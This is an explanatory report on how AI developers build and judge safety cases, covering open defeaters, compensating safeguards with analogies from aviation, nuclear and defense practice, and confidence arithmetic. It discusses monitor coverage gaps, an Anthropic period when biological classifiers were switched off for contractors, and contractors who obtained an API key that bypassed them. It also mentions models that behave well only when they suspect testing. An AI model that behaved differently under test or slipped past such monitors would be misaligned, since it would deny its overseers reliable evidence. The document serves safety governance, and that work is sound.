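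The score also leaves out how bad the harm would be if the claim were false. Its impact figures come from multiplying the confidence levels of the separate claims, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending for general use in August 2025. The score is a reasonable way to schedule work within a team, but it should not be used to decide what a board hears about. The defeaters that take the most effort to resolve, such as the possibility that a model behaves well only during tests, can stay at the bottom of the list for months. A board should see any open defeater that could overturn the top claim, whatever its score.

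### What one open defeater does to the rest of the case

In Assurance 2.0, a claim becomes unsupported as soon as someone raises a defeater against it, and stays unsupported until someone addresses the defeater. Every claim that depends on it also becomes unsupported, up to and including the top-level claim.

If nobody has yet investigated the evidence about undetected attacks, the claim that monitoring catches every new type of attack within a day is unsupported, and so is the seven-day claim. The next claim up, that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, then loses its support, as does the top claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The claims supported by tests of conventional attacks still stand. But the top claim needs both branches, so even excellent tests of conventional attacks cannot make up for the lack of support in the other branch.

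A board that hears "49 of our 50 claims are complete" learns how much work the staff have done but not whether the case supports the release, which on these facts it does not. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to express confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. But a team can improve that figure by raising and answering many easy objections. Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, advises assessors to value the coverage, significance and diversity of defeaters more than their number.

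The rule's drawback is that it treats a case with one missing test log the same as a case in which nobody has tested the safeguards. A board that was told only "unsupported" would be told this about every frontier model and would soon ignore the label. The developer should therefore show the path from each open defeater to the top claim, and say what would resolve the defeater.

"Unsupported" also does not mean false. Evidence that companies sometimes ignore shutdown procedures casts doubt on the claim that this company would follow its own, but does not disprove it. Even if a subclaim is definitely false, the claim it was meant to support may still be true. If monitoring takes three days instead of one, the company's argument that it would meet the seven-day limit fails, but the company might still meet the limit by updating its safety case faster.

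### Recording the outcome and assigning a status

According to *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), developers usually record defeaters badly. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew 16 criteria from them. A good record describes who raised the doubt and how, which version of the system it concerns, why it matters and how severe its consequences could be. It also covers the proposed remedy and its limits, the remaining risk, and the events that should reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues also want developers to keep rejected arguments, since a later reviewer may have the same doubt. They have tried the cards on only two systems and have not yet studied how people use them, but the cards would take little effort to adopt. Recording the version is especially important for AI, because a doubt that the team refuted for one model may be valid for the next.

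The status of a claim then follows from the record:

| Outcome of the investigation | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| The team refutes the defeater | Argued, if nothing else stands against the claim |
| The team can neither refute nor sustain it | Unresolved, or compensated if a separate measure works |
| The team sustains it, which undermines the claim without disproving it | Unresolved until the team repairs the argument or the system, or compensated |
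| The team sustains it and the claim is false | Failed, or compensated |
| The developer accepts it as a residual doubt and shows that it is negligible | Argued, with the doubt on record |

A higher-level claim should get no better status than the weakest claim it depends on. If it depends on an unresolved claim, it is unresolved. If its only weakness is that it depends on a compensated claim, it is compensated. If it depends on a failed claim, it is unresolved unless there is separate proof that it is false too.

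The last row of the table is the easiest to abuse, since a developer in a hurry could call any awkward doubt negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby limit this by asking how likely it is that the developer has misjudged the doubt and what the worst consequences would be. They compare the resulting risk with a threshold for concern and sort residual doubts into four classes:

- **Significant:** a single doubt exceeds the threshold. It cannot remain as a residual doubt, and the developer must remove or mitigate it.
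- **Minor:** each doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
- **Manageable:** the developer has kept a group of minor doubts small enough that their total stays below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** the doubts are so trivial that even many of them together stay below the threshold.

They write of minor doubts that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100". Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Software cannot decide whether some test transcripts contain dangerous help, so people judge them and sometimes make mistakes. If each judgment adds a risk of 1 in 2 million, ten add 1 in 200,000, which is below the threshold, but a hundred add 1 in 20,000, five times the threshold.

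Under these classes, a developer may label a claim "argued" only if the evidence and reasoning establish it, every claim and sideclaim beneath it is also argued, and no significant doubt remains. Negligible doubts may remain, as may minor doubts if they form a manageable group, meaning the developer has counted them, set a maximum number and shown that their total effect is negligible. If the number later exceeds the maximum, the claim loses the label.

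The rule depends on the threshold, which Bloomfield and Rushby leave to expert judgment. The board should approve the threshold before the results come in, or staff will be tempted to set it just above the doubts they have. When the potential harm is catastrophic, few doubts will qualify as minor. If nobody can estimate how large a doubt is, the developer has not shown that it is negligible.

### Hazards that nobody has thought of

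Any case that works through a list of hazards has a sideclaim that the list is complete. No developer in any industry can be certain of this. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such a case amounts to the claim that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". For conventional systems, they accept evidence that a competent team carefully applied a well-established method of hazard analysis. That is reasonable for an airliner, which resembles earlier airliners whose accidents investigators have studied for decades. Frontier models have a short history, and each new one may be able to do things its predecessors could not.

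The cyber misuse case relies on monitoring for attacks that nobody has imagined and so nobody can test for. The developer watches for new attacks after release and takes the model offline if one appears. But monitoring has defeaters of its own, such as evidence that some attacks go unnoticed for weeks. If the developer accepts this as a residual doubt, it must estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do. Barrett and colleagues point out that it cannot do this convincingly, because the attack is unknown. They suspect that the same problem affects other kinds of harm and safety argument, and suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand harm whatever its source.

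Under the rule above, a doubt of unknown size cannot count as negligible. So the claim "we have identified every serious hazard" is unresolved for any frontier model today, and more testing will not change that soon. An unrestricted top claim that depends on it is therefore also unresolved.

The developer can still make a useful argument by narrowing the top claim to the hazards it has named. It might be able to argue, for example, that "deployment poses no unacceptable risk from the following six threats." The report should state right beside this claim that the developer has not established whether other serious threats exist, and describe how it looked for them. Moving this statement to an appendix would make the narrower claim misleading. Resilience could change the status of the missing claim to compensated, but only if the measure would limit harm from an unforeseen source. Release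 to a small number of vetted users might qualify because it limits how many people could exploit an unforeseen danger, but a filter that recognizes known attack methods would not.

### The objection from established safety practice

Some safety engineers doubt that what AI developers call safety cases really are safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that researchers justify safety cases for AI by citing the success of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but leave out much of what those industries do. If the methods differ too much, that success is weak evidence that the approach will work for AI.

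Their main complaint is that the AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy, whereas in established practice engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and the bird-strike test before certification is only one part of the argument for its safety. On this view, an AI developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has likewise produced only one part of the argument.

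Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards unclear. A model that pursues a badly specified goal is hazardous before anyone can say how many people it will harm, but some AI researchers count only catastrophes as hazards, which they define by thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues find errors of form as well. For example, in the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, evidence directly supports the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument connecting the two.

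The complaint about timing is the strongest, and it affects the classification because some claims are very hard to settle once training is over. If a developer needs to show that it did not reward a model for deceiving its testers, the best evidence is in the training records, and nobody can recreate those if the developer did not keep them. The search for defeaters should therefore begin before training and continue after release, and each claim's status should be updated whenever the model or its use changes. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal goes some way towards this, as it would require safety documentation before a frontier training run continues.

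The error of form is less serious. Barrett and colleagues had already supplied an argument for the claim about novel attacks, including the seven-day limit, and that argument revealed defeaters that were not visible in the claim alone. This is a reason to be strict about form, but it also suggests that AI researchers can correct such mistakes without abandoning their approach.

Established practice does not solve the hardest problem either. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by examining two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and by listing controls for each during development, deployment and later use. These hazards are two examples among potentially many, so a complete version would still need the sideclaim that the list covers every hazard.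 They also accept that some risk will always remain, and expect many of the quantitative methods used in other industries to work poorly for AI.

Their critique is a good reason to start earlier and define hazards more carefully. Defeaters are still useful, because they help test any argument, whether or not its author calls it a safety case. But a developer should not claim the credibility of nuclear or aviation safety for a document it wrote in the weeks before a launch. Directors can check this by asking when the team opened its first defeater and whether any defeater has changed how the company trained a model.

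## Compensating measures and conditional approval

A developer that cannot refute a defeater often points to a safeguard elsewhere. Its model may know enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, but a filter blocks the dangerous answers. If the filter really does limit the harm, the claim moves from unresolved to compensated. Nearly every developer has some safeguard it could point to, so the label needs strict conditions. A safeguard should count as a compensating measure only if it passes five tests:

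1. It answers a named defeater.
2. It does not fail for the same reason as the assurance it replaces.
3. It is running across the whole scope of the claim.
4. Somebody has measured how well it works.
5. It has an owner and an end date.

### Why each test is needed

A developer that reports a compensating safeguard should name the defeater, meaning the specific doubt the safeguard addresses. "We have strong safeguards" is too general to check. Suppose the open doubt is that a novice could get the model to explain how to grow a pathogen. A filter on the model's answers addresses that doubt. A well-guarded data center would help against theft of the model's weights but not against this. Once the developer writes the doubt beside the safeguard, a director with no technical training can often see whether they match.

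A second safeguard adds less protection when it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose 1 attack in 10 gets past the model's refusals, and 1 in 10 gets past the filter. If the failures are unrelated, 1 attack in 100 gets past both. But if a quarter of the attacks that defeat the refusals also defeat the filter, 1 in 40 gets through. Shared causes are easy to overlook. A filter built from the same model may miss the same disguised request, and one setting may switch off two safeguards that look separate on a diagram.

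A compensating measure should cover the full scope of the safety claim it supports. A claim about "all outside users" covers contractors, testers, customers with exemptions and anyone holding a stolen key. Sampling also limits what a measure covers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor of Anthropic's internal traffic samples some kinds of use at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor that samples at random will miss any particular bad exchange 99.8% of the time. Such sampling may be enough to detect a recurring problem, but it cannot compensate for missing safeguards when a single bad exchange could cause the harm.

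Anthropic tested how well its biological classifiers work with automated evaluations and with people trying to break them, including outsiders in a program that pays for successful attacks. This is the right kind of evidence, but a filter that blocks all 300 attacks in a test could still miss about 1 in 100. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Anthropic concedes in its scaling policy that it faces "continually adaptive attackers", so last year's measurement is weak evidence of how well the classifiers will block this year's attacks.

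Each compensating measure should have **a named owner and an end date**. The owner is responsible for noticing when the measure stops working and has the authority to restrict the model. On the end date, the claim goes back to unresolved unless the owner has produced fresh evidence. If a developer intends to keep a classifier forever, the end date is the deadline for testing it again.

Few safeguards for frontier models would pass all five tests today. A filter that stops most attacks still reduces risk, and the developer should get credit for that in the estimate of residual risk. Directors use the status only to see whether they can treat a gap in the argument as covered. If a filter fails even one test, the claim is unresolved. Executives can still approve the release, but the report should name the failed test so that they know what they are accepting.

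### Aviation: another way to meet the rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve an aircraft design that does not comply with a particular airworthiness rule. Under section 21.21 of the federal aviation regulations, it must first find that any unmet provisions are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety".

For example, a long-standing design rule requires a warning to sound when the air in an airliner's cabin becomes as thin as it is at 10,000 feet. The airport serving La Paz, Bolivia, is above 13,000 feet, so an alarm that followed the rule literally would sound on the runway. Pilots who got used to ignoring it might then ignore a real warning. The FAA has accepted designs that raise the trigger altitude for flights to and from such airports, provided that other features still protect the crew from a real loss of pressure.

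An aircraft manufacturer has to identify the rule it does not meet, describe the compensating features and any operating limits they depend on, and explain why the result is as safe as the rule intended. The FAA summarizes the finding in a public memorandum and lists it in the aircraft's type certificate data sheet, the public record of what the agency approved. A manufacturer that cannot show that its design is as safe has to petition for an exemption instead and argue that it would be in the public interest. Outsiders can therefore tell whether the manufacturer provided the intended level of safety by other means or received an exemption from the rule.

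AI developers could copy this separation with little effort. The standard of equivalence is harder to copy because the FAA can compare a substitute measure with the level of safety an existing rule was meant to provide, and no such benchmark exists for a model that might help a novice make a weapon. An AI developer would first have to state how much protection the missing assurance was supposed to provide.

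An equivalent-safety finding also has no end date. That suits an aircraft, whose design stays fixed until the manufacturer applies to change it. But AI developers replace their models every few months and attackers keep finding new methods, so a similar finding for an AI model should have an end date.

### Nuclear plants: temporary substitutes that stay

US nuclear plants take "compensatory measures" when an existing safeguard stops working. If a camera on the perimeter fence fails, for example, the plant can post a guard there until technicians repair the camera. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) security regulations (10 CFR 73.55) require the substitute to provide protection equivalent to what the equipment provided before it failed, and the plant must put the substitute in place within set times. The plant must work out its criteria and measures in advance and describe the time limits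 in security plans that the NRC reviews.

For other faulty safety equipment, the plant records the problem and the temporary measure in its own files, which NRC inspectors can read. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should expect an explicit justification if the plant delays the repair past its next refueling outage. Plants refuel every 18 to 24 months, so even this deadline can be up to two years away.

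Fire protection at nuclear plants shows what can happen when the deadline is weak. In 1992 the NRC warned that Thermo-Lag, a material many plants used to shield electrical cables from fire, had failed in tests. It asked the plants to take compensatory measures such as fire watches, in which workers patrol for signs of fire. A patrol does not depend on the faulty material, so it passes the test of separate causes. But an hourly patrol does not do the same job as a barrier that should hold back flames for one or three hours.

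The patrols were also meant to be temporary. In *Nuclear Safety* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office found that some reactors had relied on such measures for years instead of making repairs. The NRC had no central database of these measures and how long they had lasted, so it could not easily see the pattern. A director who approves temporary safeguards one at a time has the same problem, which a single list showing the age of each safeguard would solve.

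### Computer security: a plan to fix it later

US government agencies keep a "plan of action and milestones" for known weaknesses in their computer systems. In a 2001 memorandum, M-02-01, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, required each entry to give the weakness, the office responsible for it, the resources needed, the completion date, the milestones, how the agency discovered the weakness, and its current status. The agency may not alter the original completion date, so if the work slips, it must record the new date beside the old one.

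That last rule is worth copying exactly. If a safety team can overwrite its deadlines, it can postpone the same test four times and still appear to its board to be on schedule.

A plan to fix a weakness protects nobody until it is carried out. If a developer promises to install better monitoring by March, any claim that depends on that monitoring is still unresolved in January. US computer security practice also distinguishes planned fixes from protection already in place. Under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that cannot use a standard safeguard may choose a "compensating control", but it must explain why it could not use the standard one and how the substitute gives comparable protection. A senior official must then accept the remaining risk before the system can operate.

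The Defense Department sets a firmer limit for contractors that handle its sensitive information. At level 2 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a contractor can receive conditional status if it scores at least 80% on the 110 security requirements, but it must already meet certain important ones. The conditional status expires if the contractor doesn't meet the rest within 180 days.

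The 80% score is the part that applies least well to AI, for the same reason that a board learns little from "49 of our 50 claims are complete." The list of requirements that must be closed is more useful. Before a model is ready, a board could decide which claims must always be resolved before release.

The four systems differ in what they make the applicant disclose:

| System | What the applicant must disclose | How long the arrangement lasts |
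|---|---|---|
| FAA equivalent-safety finding | The rule not met, the compensating features and limits, and the argument for equivalence | As long as the approved design |
| NRC compensatory measure for security | Criteria and measures for replacing lost protection, and the time allowed to put them in place | Until the plant restores the equipment |
| Federal plan of action and milestones | The weakness and its source, the office responsible, resources, milestones, the original deadline and any delay | Until the agency fixes the weakness, with no general limit |
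| Defense contractor's conditional status | Its score and the requirements still open | 180 days |

### Approval with a list of open issues

A regulator can give interim approval when a safety case is incomplete. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation examines a reactor design before anyone builds it at a particular site, in a process called generic design assessment (GDA). In December 2011, it gave interim design acceptance to two reactors, the UK EPR from EDF and Areva and Westinghouse's AP1000. It published the "GDA issues" it still wanted settled, 31 for the EPR and 51 for the AP1000, and required the companies to supply a plan for resolving each one.

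The regulator judged each of these issues significant but solvable. It would not consider allowing safety-related construction of the reactor's central buildings until the companies had resolved them all. It kept a separate list of less serious "assessment findings", which a future operator could deal with later.

The EPR's original design relied heavily on computer-based systems for both control and protection, and the regulator worried that a common fault could disable them together. EDF and Areva agreed to add a backup that did not use computers, but they had not supplied enough design information about it by the time of the interim acceptance, so the regulator included it in the list of unresolved issues. An AI developer that used one language model to monitor another would face a similar objection and would need at least one safeguard of a different kind, such as a limit on who can use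 the model.

The EPR received full acceptance a year later. The AP1000 did not receive it until March 2017, partly because Westinghouse suspended the work for several years while it had no British customer. The delay put nobody in danger because the conditional approval did not permit construction.

The main difficulty in applying this approach to AI is that a developer has to train a frontier model before testing it, and the model could cause harm while staff are testing or using it. A reactor design, by contrast, cannot hurt anyone while it exists only on paper. Conditional approval of an AI model therefore always means accepting some exposure, and the board needs to know how much. A developer might allow 50 employees to use a model with no internet access while two claims are unresolved. If it instead let the whole company use the model with full access to the company's code, it would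 be taking most of the risk that the conditions were meant to postpone.

A useful conditional approval would state what use it allows in the meantime, which claims are unresolved, what evidence would resolve each one, and when that evidence is due. It should also state that the permission lapses automatically if the deadline passes without that evidence, as it does for defense contractors. Otherwise, someone has to persuade busy executives to withdraw a model that customers already like.

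### Who may accept the risk

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), bases who should sign off on a hazard on its level of risk. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level. The standard counts any hazard that could kill one person or cause $10 million in losses as catastrophic. A catastrophic hazard is "high" risk if it is likely to occur sometime in the life of an item, "serious" if unlikely but possible, and "medium" if so unlikely that engineers can assume it may never occur.

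Before the military exposes people to a known hazard, someone of the right rank must accept the risk:

| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, who heads its weapons buying |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| Medium or low | The program manager |

A representative of the equipment's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The program manager, who is under the most pressure to deliver on time, therefore cannot accept these risks alone.

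The matrix is weak for unresolved claims because nobody knows the probability. A team could choose an optimistic figure and keep the decision at its own level. For software, MIL-STD-882E instead has engineers rate how much control the software has and how severe the harm could be. The most critical software requires the most thorough analysis and testing. If the developer leaves any of that work undone, the program must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

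When evidence for a safety claim is missing and the harm would be catastrophic, AI developers should send the decision to the person who accepts the largest risks, whatever probability the team has guessed. Otherwise, staff would have a reason to avoid tests that might take the decision away from them. Frontier developers already leave the final decision to senior executives, so this rule would matter most for internal use, exemptions granted to particular users, and settings that turn safeguards off. The board could also require executives to bring it any unresolved claim above a certain severity. The military's requirement for users' agreement is harder to copy, because the people an engineered pathogen might kill have no representative inside an AI company.

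### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a gap in one compensating measure, the company's biological classifiers. Because of a setting meant for internal use, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's platforms for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Those platforms handled 133 million exchanges in that period, or roughly 400,000 a day.

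The Next Web reports that vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Many vendors' checks were not "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the less sophisticated of the two groups of would-be weapon makers that Anthropic worries about. Before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, such as red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

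The scope test would have caught this. A developer sets the classifier to block a harmless phrase, then sends that phrase through every route by which people reach the model. On the contractor platforms, the phrase would have gone through unblocked on the first day. But the test covers only the routes somebody has listed, and Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

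A better check would compare the number of exchanges the developer's models handled with the number its classifiers screened. The developer can count the exchanges without relying on the safety team's own list, because each one uses computing power that the company has to track and pay for. A difference of 400,000 a day would be hard to miss. Some of the difference would be legitimate, because Anthropic exempts certain trusted users, but each exemption should have an owner who can account for it.

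Anthropic's wording could also hide such a gap. For known types of biological weapon, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends that developers argue that people will not become significantly more dangerous through their use of "product surfaces" or through stolen weights. It is unclear whether a platform for paid contractors counts as a product surface. The policy calls for developers to account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces" only at its threshold for AI that can automate research. A board should ask for a claim that covers everyone who can reach the model, by any route.

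The other tests would have helped less. Measuring effectiveness would not have revealed the gap, since a classifier can perform well in tests and still be switched off elsewhere. An end date on the setting might have shortened the gap. If the setting had expired after 90 days, someone would have had to justify renewing it in August 2025.

The gap lasted so long because logging did not meet the test of separate causes. The setting that caused the gap had also switched off logging, so no reviewer received a warning. If logging had run separately, reviewers would have had some chance of noticing flagged conversations that had not been blocked.

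After Anthropic learned of the gap, it used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people sent through the platforms during the period. According to The Next Web, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

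This evidence is reassuring about ordinary contractors but weaker about red-teamers. A red-teaming job was one of the easiest ways for an attacker to gain access, and it would have given them an excuse to ask dangerous questions. Yet staff read only 30 of about 378 red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have had a little more than an even chance of including any of them. Reading the remaining 348 would have been a small job compared with screening 133 million exchanges.

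Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the argument, an attacker would need sustained help over several weeks. thezvi doubts that this is true in general, because an attacker who is stuck on one step might need only a single answer. Both views could be right about different attackers, so the risk is lower because the conversations were short, but it is not zero.

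Anthropic's decision to raise its February risk rating to "low" seems reasonable, since a safeguard that its argument relied on had been missing for tens of thousands of people, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had been harmed. A board that saw only the new rating would miss the more useful fact that the February rating depended on a claim about scope that nobody had checked.

The contractor platforms had a second problem. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but learned about it only through a tip from outside the company.

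The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi don't explain how Anthropic discovered the longer gap, and Anthropic's directors should ask. If a routine check found it, the same check may find others. If an employee came across it by chance, Anthropic has little reason to believe that its other safeguards are running everywhere it thinks they are. It should then treat its claims about their coverage as unresolved until it has compared the traffic on every route with the traffic the safeguards screened.

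## Estimating confidence in a safety claim

A director who reads that a claim is "argued" cannot tell whether the assessors are 90% or 99.9% sure of it. When the possible harm is catastrophic, that difference can matter more than the risk figure in the claim. Assessors can state their confidence in each claim as a probability and combine these figures into one for the whole case. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on how the claims are related, and many of the inputs are guesses.

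### Confidence in a single claim

In Barrett and colleagues' cyber misuse case, three subclaims support the claim that a developer would take its model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. An assessor estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true given the evidence, then multiplies that probability by their confidence in the sideclaim that makes the evidence relevant. For the subclaim about the shutdown, the evidence is a successful drill, and the sideclaim is that the drill was realistic. If a realistic drill would make the assessor 80% confident in the subclaim, but they are only 70% sure that the drill was realistic, their confidence in the subclaim is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

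Barrett and colleagues made up these figures to illustrate the method:

| Subclaim | Probability given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Confidence in the subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company takes the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

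The multiplication is cautious, because it gives an unrealistic drill no value at all.

A high probability in the second column may depend little on the evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) models a program that passes its tests, again with invented figures. The assessors end up 99.5% confident that the program is correct, but the same figures imply that they were already about 98.5% confident before testing. A correct program would nearly always pass, but an incorrect one would pass 33% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the program is correct. The weak point is the standard testers use to decide what counts as a pass. Checking first that the program's specification is clear enough to test reduces that 33% to 13%.

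For any AI safety test, directors can ask how likely a dangerous model would be to get the same result. If it would be almost as likely as a safe model, as a scheming model would be, even a perfect score should barely change anyone's confidence that the model is safe.

### When every claim has to hold

The seven-day claim needs all three subclaims. Barrett and colleagues tried the two formulas that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time. One multiplies the confidence levels:

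0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218, or about 22%

The other formula adds up the doubts, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. The three doubts, 52%, 19% and 44%, add up to 115%. Since doubt cannot exceed 100%, the formula gives a confidence of 0 in the seven-day claim. This is a lower limit that holds however the subclaims depend on each other, so a result of 0 means only that the figures don't guarantee any confidence above 0.

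Barrett and colleagues' own total is 17%, because they also count their 80% confidence in the sideclaim that each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Refuting the two open defeaters would raise the total to only about 28%, based on the improved figures they assume for each. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the sideclaims and from evidence unrelated to either defeater.

The 22% figure is the chance that all three subclaims are true. A director should not read it as the chance that the company would meet its deadline, because the company could still meet the deadline if one of the subclaims were false.

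Long arguments make high confidence very hard to reach. The fragment has seven components: three judgments about evidence, a sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. To be 95% confident overall, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, whichever formula they used. With 50 components, an assessor multiplying the confidences would need about 99.9% in each. No expert can reliably tell 99.3% from 98% when judging whether executives would switch off a profitable model.

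The formulas also penalize thoroughness. A team that splits a vague step into five explicit ones, each with a small doubt, will usually get a lower score than a team that leaves the step vague. If a board set a minimum score, staff would have a reason to write shorter cases. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but the score then depends partly on how much they choose to add.

### Why the formula has to fit the argument

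Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 revision no longer recommends either formula for general use. They found that both give very low results for any argument of realistic size and are largely indifferent to how the argument works. Their new method starts by asking how the subclaims support the claim above them. With confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% in three subclaims, the answer makes an enormous difference:

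| How the three subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| They are lines of evidence for the same thing, and the strongest covers everything the others do | The highest of the three | 90% |
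| They are independent lines of evidence for the same thing | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

In the third row, 0.89 is the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true. Where subclaims cover separate parts of the risk, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence values, weighting each by its part's share of the concern.

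The seven-day claim describes a sequence of steps, since staff can only respond to an attack that somebody has detected. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked it and again got about 22%. They consider multiplication exactly right here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The low total therefore comes from the invented inputs, not the formula.

But if a developer treated the same three subclaims as independent lines of evidence, it would report 1 − (0.52 × 0.19 × 0.44), or about 96%. That figure would be meaningless, because fast paperwork cannot make up for an attack that nobody noticed. A director can catch this mistake without checking the arithmetic by asking whether the safety claim would still hold if one subclaim were false.

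### Two lines of evidence

Independent lines of evidence can justify high confidence even when each is imperfect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might if something went wrong. Testing makes the assessors 95% confident, and a tool that analyzes the code without running it makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

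This depends on a sideclaim that the two lines of evidence are different enough. If the assessors are 90% confident of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get an overall confidence of about 89.5%. They conclude that a second line of evidence adds little when its independence is in doubt.

That result is too pessimistic, because it is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and additional favorable evidence should not reduce confidence. The multiplication gives no weight to either line of evidence if the two are not independent. If the only doubt is about independence, the worst case is that the code analysis adds nothing, which leaves the 95% from testing. Confidence is then at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. A developer that reports 89.5% should explain what else could be wrong with the evidence.

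Dependence between lines of evidence matters most obviously when each line is weak. If two lines each give 49% confidence, the formula for independent evidence gives a combined 74%. But the true figure is 49% if both lines remove exactly the same doubts, and 98% if they remove entirely different ones. A developer could report any of these three figures without changing either estimate.

With stronger evidence, the range is narrow but can still matter. If two lines of evidence give 95% and 90% confidence in the claim, combined confidence must be between 95% and 100%. The remaining doubt is 0.5% if the two lines are independent and 5% if their doubts overlap completely. Where the harm would be catastrophic, that tenfold difference could decide whether the developer should go ahead.

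Different tests of a frontier model often fail for the same reason. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass both automated tests and expert attempts to provoke bad behavior, so the two are not fully independent evidence. Records of how the developer trained the model would be a more independent source. When the dependencies are too complicated for these formulas, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect which others, with a probability for each link. They warn that software cannot generate the network from the safety case, because the case does not record the dependencies, so someone has to work them out.

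### Doubt about the argument can outweigh the risk

Developers can also put a probability inside a claim. In their 2026 study of a fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues wrote the top claim this way: the company's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining such a figure with doubt about the argument behind it:

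**R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)**

R is the overall risk, and P(ok) is the probability that the safety argument is correct. R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is not. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident in the argument, the risk is 1 in 10,000 if they are right, and it is 1 in 100 if they are wrong:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 6 in 10,000

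About 84% of this risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If engineers halved the claimed risk, the total would fall only from about 6 to 5.5 in 10,000. Halving the chance that the argument is wrong would reduce it to about 3.5 in 10,000. A developer in this position should therefore spend its next month testing the argument instead of improving a safeguard that is already excellent if the argument is right.

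The weakest input is usually R(not ok), because the developer has to estimate the risk in circumstances it has failed to understand. If that risk were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the total would be about 51 in 10,000. A developer that uses the formula should show the result for several values of R(not ok).

### A limit for when nobody knows how wrong the argument could be

Sometimes nobody can defend any figure for R(not ok). Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive a limit that does not need one. They consider a safety system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on an occasion when it has to work. Suppose an expert will say only that they are 1 − x confident that this probability is below y. The worst situation consistent with that statement is that the failure probability is right at y if the expert is correct, and that the system always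 fails if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then no more than:

**(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy**

If the expert is 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001. The limit is just over 5%, or about 1 in 20, and the 1 in 10,000 figure has almost no effect on it. To guarantee an overall figure of 1 in 1,000 in this way, the expert would need about 99.95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. Even if the claim were that the system never fails, the expert would need 99.9% confidence in it to guarantee the same overall figure.

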